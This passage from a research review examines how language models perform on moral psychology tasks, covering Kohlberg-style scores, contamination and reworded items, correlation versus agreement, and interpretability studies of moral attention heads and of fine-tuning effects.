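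This gap is wider than the one on the Defining Issues Test, where people and models rank considerations written by somebody else. On that test, average adults give 40% to 46% of the points to postconventional considerations, and recent chatbots give about 58% to 64%. When they produce their own reasons, the figures are roughly 20% for adults and 86% for models. The comparison is loose because the models and human samples differ between the studies, but it fits the idea that much of the difference between models and ordinary adults is in how they write. Many people can recognise a principle as important without being inclined to talk about universal human dignity.

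### High scores and mature reasoning

Kasat and colleagues call the pattern moral ventriloquism. They propose that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that normally lies behind it. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, raise a similar objection. They point out that models have no childhood and do not progress through stages, so a high placement may reflect only a good command of the language of rights and principles. When Neuman and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to estimate how often their own difficult moral decisions fell at each stage, the models put most of them at stages 5 and 6 and spread human decisions more widely. These estimates are self-descriptions, not observations of how the models decide.

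The objection that language models had no childhood is correct but limited. A person's moral stage implies a history, because someone at stage 5 has usually passed through stage 3 and can explain what was wrong with it. A model's score implies no such history, so it is a mistake to say that GPT-4 has developed as far as a graduate student. The model's reasons may still have substance, however. If an adult learned to weigh rights against laws from books in a single year, we would judge the result mainly by how well they weighed them. The more serious question is whether the principles a model states have anything to do with its choices.

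Kasat and colleagues report that each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another, and they describe the responses as logically indistinguishable. This is weaker evidence for ventriloquism than it first appears, because a stage is a coarse label. An answer that appeals to a right to life in Heinz's case and an answer about a patient's right to the truth can both belong to stage 5 and have quite different content. Getting the same stage on six dilemmas therefore doesn't show that a model ignored what was in the stories.

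They also found that some models justified their choices with stage 5 or 6 language while choosing actions that fitted stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Such inconsistency would be damaging, but Kohlberg's scheme assigns stages to the reasons for a choice rather than to the choice itself. Reasons at any stage can support either stealing the drug or leaving it alone in the Heinz dilemma. Researchers therefore have to decide which choices count as low-stage, and that decision could produce part of the mismatch. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated.

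The cause of the lofty language is also unclear. Kasat and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on human ratings, since raters probably reward talk of rights and dignity. They acknowledge that this makes the result partly circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what such training aims for, and that the judge models went through similar training. As a partial control, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model they describe as having lower stage scores, but its average of 5.33 is higher than those of GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00). The type of training had no reliable overall effect, and the study included no base model.

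Changing the facts of a dilemma would give better evidence of whether a model's stated principles guide its choice. All eight models in the study by Neuman and colleagues answered that Heinz should steal the drug once the researchers pressed them to decide. But in the standard story he has strong reasons to steal it, because the price is extortionate, he has tried every legal route, and the drug is sure to work. The researchers suggest varying the chance of success, or making the theft harm other patients. A model whose answers put life above property ought to be less likely to endorse the theft if the stolen dose would have saved someone else. Kasat and colleagues propose a complementary test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer leads to the wrong action. Either experiment could show whether the principles guide the choice with almost no reference to the stage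 score.

### Models asked to play children

If models sound like philosophers by default, researchers might try telling them to answer as a child. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to act as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16 years old and gave them ten tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children. The tasks cover vocabulary, memory, visual puzzles and speed, and none is a moral vignette.

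When the models were only told what age to play, their scores did not change steadily with age. GPT-5.4 got 53% of the available points as a seven-year-old, 49% as a ten-year-old, 46% at thirteen and 52% at sixteen. The team then gave the models detailed guidance drawn from recordings and writings of real children, with limits on vocabulary, memory and steps of reasoning, and a list of errors typical of each age. GPT-5.4's scores then rose with age, from 41% at seven to 42% at ten, 49% at thirteen and 50% at sixteen. Three other proprietary models showed similar trends, but two smaller open models did not.

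Even then, the models imitated children inconsistently. While playing a child of six to eight, GPT-5.4 got full marks for repeating strings of digits, which real children of that age find hard. When the models did make childlike errors, the guidance often included instructions to make them. For instance, younger characters were meant to be easily misled about quantity by the height or area of an arrangement.

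The same difficulty would affect a moral version. A model playing a four-year-old might well pick the child with the big accidental ink stain as the naughtier one, because Piaget's story and its usual answer are in many textbooks. A harder test would be whether the model reproduces the pattern from the Boston museum, where children aged five and over were more willing to punish an accident than to call the culprit naughty. If it reproduced that difference, and its growth between the ages of five and eight, without guidance describing it, the model would at least be drawing on information about children beyond the textbook anecdote.

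## Reworded items, new items and measures of agreement

Textbook knowledge is a problem for every study in which a model answers like a person, whether or not it is playing a child. Suppose a model says that pushing a child off a swing is wrong even if the teacher allows it. The model may be recalling a published item, since its training text may include Turiel's vignettes and children's usual answers to them. Or the story may be new to the model, but it may recognise the story as a test of the textbook finding that people still condemn harmful acts when an authority permits them. Or it may be generalizing from everyday moral talk, such as that in novels, advice columns and parents' complaints about other children's behaviour.

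A model recalls a test item or a finding because of contamination, meaning its training data included text about the test. It can generalize from everyday talk without such text, and of the three, only this generalization shows what a model can learn from ordinary writing.

There is good reason to suspect contamination. When Kosoy and colleagues piloted their child experiments on LaMDA, it cited published papers, so they changed the names and objects. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models reproduced the questions accurately, showed knowledge of how psychologists score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a desired score. The study did not measure how far this knowledge distorts results, and questionnaires differ from vignettes. But a model that has learned what a test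 measures can give the expected answer to an item it has never seen, and changing the names does not prevent this.

### Same words, different meaning

Changing one word turns "Sam pushes Ben off the swing" into "Sam pushes Ben on the swing", which describes a kind act instead of a harmful one. A model that relies on its memory of the original sentence will tend to label both acts as wrong.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made changes like this to 30 short scenarios from earlier research. They asked 374 American adults to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

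On average, people rated campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. When "to shame him" was changed to "to shave him" in a scenario about cutting off a village elder's beard, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

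| Model | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's own ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and their ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54. So people's ratings of the old sentences predicted their ratings of the new ones as well as GPT-4o mini's ratings of the new sentences did. Llama and Centaur predicted people's ratings somewhat better, and Centaur's extra training on human responses made hardly any difference.

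Some of the reworded items are absurd. One is about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might reasonably take the wording for a mistake, although the instructions warned that strange words were not errors. That explanation doesn't apply to the item about prisoners, a sensible sentence that GPT-4o mini still misjudged. All four models are old, and someone would have to rerun the 30 pairs on current models before drawing conclusions about them.

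A model that passes this test cannot be repeating the published rating, because that rating is wrong for the new sentence. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may be recalling the original item, but Schröder and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that models generalize to text with similar wording even when the meaning differs. Such a model would also fail on sentences that no psychologist had published.

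A version of the method that changes less adds a morally relevant fact and leaves the rest of the story alone. Sauter and Schirmer did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, and compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 scenarios. Every type of added fact made people more willing to break a rule. People responded somewhat more to a benefit for somebody close to them than to a description of the good consequences, whereas most models responded most to the consequences. A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios was also a poor predictor of whether its judgments would shift as theirs did. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict in 65% of the original scenarios, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of fact. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched only 35% of the verdicts, yet two of its three correlations were higher,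 at 0.52 and 0.61. With 20 scenarios these correlations could easily be off by several tenths, so the ranking of the two models is doubtful. Even so, a researcher who tests only the original stories can't assume that a model will respond to added facts as people do.

### Same meaning, different form

The opposite check changes something that shouldn't affect the answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran an earlier study by Takemoto in which language models answered the Moral Machine's questions about whom a self-driving car should spare. They kept the dilemmas the same but renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B changed 53% of its answers, Mistral 7B 38%, Llama 3 8B 36% and Llama 3.1 70B 20%. Answering at random would change about 50%.

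Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the earlier design. The choice that favoured older people over younger ones was Case 1 in 6,385 of Takemoto's scenarios and Case 2 in only 2,071, so a model that tended to print "Case 1" would have appeared to favour older people. After they balanced the options, one small model chose Case 2 99% of the time, regardless of who was in it. The larger models still showed some consistent preferences, though these often differed from those in the original study. A test that gives a model the swing story and always lists "wrong" before "all right" has the same flaw.

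Dilemmas are hard cases, however. When one option was plainly better, the models were accurate under every version of the prompt. Labels should therefore matter less in an item about hitting a classmate than in one where the experimenter has matched stealing a biscuit with an equally serious breach of custom.

Phrasing can have the same effect as labels. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which rewording a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's recommendation. Wording also influenced people, as it does children, but much less. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retells it as a story about an airplane crash, and most of the models answered the new version inconsistently with the old one. Even in the original version, many models said diverting the trolley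 was permissible but declined to do it, or said it was impermissible but did it.

Irrelevant passages can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages before moral questions. The passages were pleasant (describing a picnic, for example), neutral, or unpleasant (describing a foul smell). In scenarios with one clearly better action, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that action by over 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered it. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop probably came from adding a passage, whatever its tone.

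The questions most like those in child interviews came from a set of 500 in the form "Is this wrong?". Unpleasant passages raised Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points compared with no passage, and by more than 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, showed no reliable effect on these questions. The passages averaged 941 characters and the questions 57, which is a severe test for a small model. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced but did not eliminate the effect in the clear-cut scenarios, and telling it to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Some psychologists report that smells and noise also affect people's moral behaviour, so a model whose answers change a little is not necessarily unlike us, although critics dispute those experiments.

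These checks rule out the possibility that a verdict came from the format and had little to do with the story. A model that gives the same verdict under every label may be recalling an item, recalling a finding or generalizing, and none of the checks can identify which.

### New stories

A model cannot recall an item that has never been published. For this reason, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, wrote a new story to study a recently discovered bias, which is that people blame a machine more than a human driver for the same accident. They had already tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on stories from earlier papers. In the new story, a vehicle suddenly changes lane on a cold and windy day, and a supermarket's driver swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. In the other version, the supermarket's vehicle drives itself. They asked 259 Chinese adults,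 and each model in 117 separate chats per version, to rate blame from 1 to 10.

| Respondents | Human driver | Self-driving vehicle | Difference in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Both models showed the bias. GPT-4's bias was about twice as large as people's in points, and five times as large when measured by d, which divides the difference by the spread of the answers. GPT-3.5 had a smaller difference in points than people but a larger d, because its answers varied so little from chat to chat. Almeida and colleagues had also found little variation in other models' answers.

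So the models did not need this particular story in their training text. They could still have read that people judge machines more harshly, since that finding was already published. Another experiment is evidence against this being the full explanation. In four older scenarios about unlucky accidents, people had rated a driverless car's action as more intentional than a human driver's and the car as more responsible. The models mostly rated the car's action as less intentional, and GPT-3.5 rated the car as less responsible in all four. If the models were repeating the published finding, they should have judged the car more harshly on those questions too. They may still have generalized from everyday text, since people had been complaining about driverless cars for years.

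New stories can also be too easy. A typical vignette, especially one written for children, contains little except the morally relevant facts, so the respondent doesn't have to find them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, wrote new scenarios that mixed those facts with irrelevant details. Several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts, although models had done better than people on scenarios without such details.

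### High correlation with poor agreement

Most claims that models and people judge alike are based on a correlation. The best-known figure comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.95. Many readers took it as a sign that models could substitute for human participants.

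A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together in exact proportion. It doesn't depend on how high the ratings are overall, so adding 3 to every rating in one set leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented ratings below show, on a scale from 0 to 10, how wrong each act is when a teacher has allowed it. Suppose that any rating above 3 counts as "wrong".

| Act, with the teacher's permission (invented data) | People | Model |
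|---|---|---|
| Wearing pyjamas to school | 1 | 4 |
| Chewing gum in class | 2 | 5 |
| Taking a classmate's biscuit | 4 | 7 |
| Pushing a child off a swing | 6 | 9 |
| Hitting a classmate | 7 | 10 |

The correlation between people's ratings and the model's is exactly 1. Yet people rate wearing pyjamas and chewing gum as acceptable once the teacher allows them, while the model still rates them as wrong. They therefore disagree completely on the only question about custom in the moral/conventional task. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in level and spread, is only 0.54 for these ratings. The average gap of 3 points shows the disagreement more simply.

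Grizzard and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. Averaging explains part of that difference, because the means of hundreds of answers seldom coincide exactly, but a model that gives the same score to situations people consider very different still misses a distinction that people make.

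The choice of scenarios can also inflate a correlation. In the 30 original scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used, every average human rating was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A judge that gave +1 to each good act and −1 to each bad one would correlate with those averages at 0.99, equal to the best models in the study and higher than GPT-3.5. A correlation of 0.99 on these items therefore shows little more than that a model can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby.

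In Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study, the models' ratings of character correlated highly with people's, but across all the ratings the models were typically 1.1 to 1.4 points away from the human averages on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison across 156 experiments in which models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions. A main effect is an overall difference, such as people rating hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Turiel's central result is an interaction, since permission matters a lot for pyjamas but hardly at all for hitting. A model that rated hitting as worse, and both acts as milder with permission, could correlate highly with people's ratings and still fail to reproduce this result.

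### An invented community

The best item for testing authority dependence would have an unfamiliar rule and an unfamiliar harm, so that the model could not answer from a remembered story or a loaded word like "hit". It might go like this. On the island of Orvel, anyone who hears humming after dark cannot recognise their own family until the next day. Carrying a blue stone over the bridge affects nobody. The islanders know this and forbid both. One night Tam hums outside Oda's window. Was that wrong? Would it be wrong if the island's council had said that people may hum after dark? The experimenter asks the same two questions about a man who carries a blue stone over the bridge.

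A second version swaps the effects, so that the stones make the people who live by the bridge forget their families and humming does nothing. If a model's answers depend on harm, it should condemn humming in the first version, even though the council permits it, and excuse it in the second. It should do the opposite for the stones. If its answers depend on associations with the words "humming" and "stone", they should be the same in both versions. The islanders could also punish the harmless act more severely. A model that judged each act by how seriously the community takes the rule would then get the answers the wrong way round.

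Jin and colleagues used a partly new item. They invented the summer camp's ban on cannonballing, but the pool, the splashing and the spoiled artwork were familiar. The question was when circumstances justify an exception without permission from an authority. Chu and colleagues also used a new story, but it was about an ordinary fatal crash.

A model might still answer the island story by recognizing that it contrasts a harm with a custom and recalling what Turiel found. One remedy is to add cases in which the textbook rule and people's judgments differ. If Oda has joined the island's night guard and the council orders humming as part of the training, the textbook rule predicts that humming is still wrong, but many adults may accept it, as about half of the participants in the study by Kelly and his colleagues accepted the abuse of commando trainees. A model that matched people's judgments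 in such a case would not be reciting the textbook rule, although its training data might include Kelly's study.

No item in a human language could exclude generalization from everyday moral talk. Experimenters shouldn't want to exclude it, because children and adults who hear about Orvel also draw on what they know about families and forgetting. Children and adults would have to take the test too, since no earlier answers exist for comparison. Once a paper prints the item along with the usual answers, both may end up in later models' training data, so researchers would need to keep some versions private or generate new islands from a template, as Fränken and colleagues did with their dilemmas.

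## Evidence from inside models and from their training

New stories can show that a model isn't reciting old answers, but not how it reaches the new ones. Two programs could both answer that pushing a child off a swing is wrong whatever the teacher says, and that chewing gum is fine once the teacher allows it. The first might have separate parts for harm and for custom. The second might judge every act with the same parts, but store a label for the kind of rule the act breaks and use it only when somebody gives permission. Both would get full marks on Turiel's interview, although only the first has the design that his theory of distinct domains might suggest.

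Researchers can swap parts of any language model in and out to learn which design is closer, provided its weights are public, something psychologists can't do with a child's brain.

### How to test one part of a model

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and it computes the next word from the last token's hidden state. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. When the text is "Mocking a crying child is", a head may carry information about "mocking" forward to "is", just before the model gives its verdict. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 512 heads.

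Activation patching shows which attention heads a verdict depends on. A researcher runs the model on "Comforting a crying child is" and saves the output of every head. The researcher then runs the model on "Mocking a crying child is", but replaces one head's output with its saved output. If "good" becomes more likely as the next word, that head carries information that affects the verdict. The researcher repeats the second run for each head.

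An attention head that changes a model's moral verdict might respond to moral matters specifically, to good and bad conduct of every kind, or only to the word "morally" in the prompt.

### The same heads for morals and manners

Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini separated these possibilities in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by some standard. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended standard, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs that at least four annotators read as intended.

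| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
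| None (description only) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

The team tested seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, along with the instruction-tuned counterpart of each. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is". To score a reply, the team added up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. The gap between the two versions' scores measures how strongly the model favors the better one.

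To find candidates for moral heads, Liga and colleagues had already patched every head on 73 other moral pairs. They picked the ten heads in each model whose effects on those pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs. Raw effects were misleading because the moral prompts produced bigger changes in almost every head. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads passed the test for a larger effect on moral pairs. The team therefore switched to shares, dividing each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten heads account for 3 units out of 10 on a moral pair and 1.5 units out of 5 on an etiquette pair. Their raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share is 0.3 on both, so the ratio of the shares is 1.

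The measured ratio, pooled over the 14 models, was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The ten heads contributed about as much to a model's judgments of rudeness to a host or a badly cut hedge as to its judgments of cruelty to a child. When morality was compared with one other norm at a time, including etiquette, the ratio stayed between 0.86 and 1.12.

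These heads matter a good deal to the verdicts. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing their output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. In a test on 400 sentences from ETHICS, a public benchmark of short scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, removing the ten heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between the two groups, while removing ten random heads took away 1% to 3%. The heads aren't specific to norms. Without "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the preference on pairs about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a village raffle, as on pairs about conduct.

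Yet the models had information about which standard applied. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then had them complete each phrase followed by "is a matter of". The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. A smaller test compared similar phrases, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. In 84% of such cases, the models gave the moral words a higher probability for the child's seatbelt, so they weren't just reacting to the topic of seatbelts.

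This information affected the verdicts only slightly. In the eight smallest models, the team removed the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the moral category. The preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11% in seven of them, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all.

The tested models therefore look more like the program with shared parts and a label. A system can tell moral wrongs from bad manners without having separate machinery for judging them, so Turiel's results don't by themselves show that such machinery exists. This doesn't contradict Turiel, who claimed that children reason differently about the two kinds of rule but made no claim about mechanisms like attention heads. Liga and colleagues also didn't ask about permission or about other countries, the questions on which judgments in the two domains should differ. A closer test would patch heads between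 "wearing pyjamas to school when the teacher allows it" and the same phrase with "forbids", and do the same for hitting. If the label has a larger effect anywhere, it should be in these comparisons.

The results are even weaker evidence about the human brain, since a child and a language model could give the same answers by different means. Liga and colleagues take no side in the dispute over human moral judgment. They also did not examine everything in the models, and the ten heads account for only about a quarter of the preference. The team did find a few hundred neurons in four Llama models whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% and hardly changed other verdicts. But on the pairs about seatbelts and similar topics, removing those neurons weakened the verdict on harming oneself about as much as the verdict on harming others.

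Their work also shows that this kind of search can easily go wrong. They looked for features, which are recurring patterns in the hidden state, that were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. Most of the features they found responded to the word "morally" and were nearly as active when a phrase about a rainy season and its harvest ended in "is morally".

### Separate directions in the hidden state

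*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* seems at first to show the opposite. Yu and colleagues treated the hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They averaged the hidden states for about 200 scenarios illustrating one of Haidt's foundations, such as care, and subtracted the average for scenarios describing breaches of convention. The difference gives a direction in that space, and texts further along it are more similar to the care scenarios. They did this for five foundations.

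They then measured how far human-labeled Reddit posts lay along each direction. In all seven base models, all five directions separated posts about the relevant foundation from the comparison posts. The average separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Adding a direction to the hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values also shifted its answers on that foundation. The shift was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

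Both results can be true because a model can label cases by the standard they involve and still judge them all with the same parts. Changing the label may change the judgment. Yu and colleagues found such labels, and Liga and colleagues found that much of the judging happens in shared parts. The shared heads also carry the label. From their output alone, a simple classifier picked the right standard out of five 83% of the time, but it did just as well with the output of ten random heads.

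Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for Haidt's view that morality has several foundations, against the view that it all comes down to harm. This reads too much into the result, because texts about disobedience and suffering use different words. A model that predicts words well will therefore represent them differently whether or not they belong to different kinds of morality.

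The directions also partly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations in small base models, using pairs that contrast a morally charged sentence with a neutral one. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 between moral foundations but only 0.013 between non-moral concepts. The overlap could reflect a general sense that something is bad, or simply emotional charge, a possibility that Reblitz-Richardson raises and does not rule out. The study included no rude or careless acts for comparison, and the shared heads suggest that the directions for those acts might overlap with the moral ones too.

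### What text prediction supplies

Much of this organisation exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. Yu and colleagues found the moral directions in every base model. Later training strengthened some and weakened others, and the changes differed between model families. Separation on care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five separations fell in Qwen2.5 7B. Liga and colleagues compared how the effect on their original moral pairs was spread over the heads of each base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found that the two patterns correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

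*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked when moral distinctions became detectable in OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose developers released copies saved every thousand steps of its early training. By step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, a probe could tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", which requires little more than a list of bad words. Harder pairs use mild words whose moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, such as a girl lying to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The probe reached the same threshold on these pairs at about step 5,000, after about 10 billion tokens, though this varied between 4,000 and 7,000 steps.

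By the end of training, the model had learned more than particular words. A probe trained on three types of hard sentence, such as those about motives, was right 85% of the time on a fourth type that shared almost no key words with them. A classifier given only which words occurred was right 60% of the time. A base model trained only to predict text can therefore represent the difference between a kind lie and a cruel one. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it when asked for a verdict.

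### The side-effect bias before and after fine-tuning

One moral bias seems almost absent from language models until they are fine-tuned. This is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful, as in Knobe's story about the chairman and the environment. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also describes Knobe's second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, in which 77% of participants called the harmful side effect intentional and 30% said the same of the helpful one.

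*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 80 stories of this kind, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The researchers ran each story 283 times per model, then subtracted the average rating for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones.

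| Model | Bias in the base model | Bias after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For 22 people who rated 20 of the same stories in an earlier experiment, the difference was 3.15.

Raimondi and colleagues then used patching on three of the models. They replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the base model's, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. At the most effective layer, the bias fell to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias and that it sits in a few middle-to-late layers. The claim about location is weaker because, unlike Liga and colleagues' method of swapping one head at a time, this method discards everything the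 fine-tuned model has computed up to that layer, so it isn't surprising that a bias introduced by fine-tuning disappears.

Another, simpler explanation for the base models' low scores is that they couldn't use the rating scale. Even averaged over 40 stories, the ratings of the three models in the main experiment varied by about 0.6 points from one run to the next. Averages of random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would vary by 0.5. Such noise can hide a bias, but it didn't hide this one completely, since the differences of 0.24 and 0.51 are too large to come from chance variation over 283 runs. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be latent in the base models and that fine-tuning amplifies it.

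The human-sized bias appears only after fine-tuning, but this experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning taught it. The base model may have already learned the bias from millions of complaints about selfish bosses, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to answer questions with sensible numbers.

An experiment on other biases shows why a score near zero in a base model is hard to interpret. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times and measured 32 biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data, but the groups were loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, grouping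 by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03.

One of these biases is the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, neither model seemed to have it: OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive. The direction of the bias depended on the base model, even though the base models had shown little bias themselves.

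The same could be true of the side-effect bias, but nobody seems to have swapped the fine-tuning data and then tested the models on Knobe's chairman story. Such an experiment should also include fine-tuning data with no moral content, such as recipes and arithmetic in question-and-answer form. If a model trained on that data still showed the bias, the ratings or values of the assistant's trainers couldn't be its source.

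### Getting moral judgments out of base models

Direct questions probably underestimate base models on moral tasks in general. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a set of crowdsourced judgments used to train the Delphi model. When asked directly whether claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" were true, Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than chance. The chat versions of the Llama models scored about 8 points higher than the base versions.

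The team then applied a method that uses no human labels. It starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random. The base model estimates how probable each label is, given all the others, and the procedure keeps adding and changing labels to make the set more predictable and free of contradictions. For example, if "stealing a phone is wrong" is labelled true, also labelling "stealing a bicycle is fine" true makes the set less predictable, so that label will probably change. In all four models, the resulting labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time, more often than the chat versions' direct answers did.

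The gains on the ETHICS benchmark varied by task. Accuracy on everyday moral judgments rose from 65% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy on judging which of two events was more pleasant rose less, from 52% to 60% in Llama and from 49% to 60% in Mistral.

Alizadeh and colleagues call the ability intrinsic to the pretrained models, which could mislead because the models learned it from human writing. Both sets of items had been public for years when these models came out, so contamination may explain some of the agreement. But the procedure gives the model no information about which answers people prefer, so the results are good evidence that base models can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable acts without training on human ratings.

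Together, the evidence on the side-effect bias and on everyday judgments suggests that models learn a great deal of moral information from text prediction, and that fine-tuning affects which parts of it appear in an answer and how strongly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) similarly argues that a model's moral-reasoning score depends both on whether it has the relevant concepts and on how later training has taught it to organise a reply. A moral/conventional task should therefore include base models and score them by the probabilities they assign to different continuations, instead of asking them for a number.

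### How much a child hears

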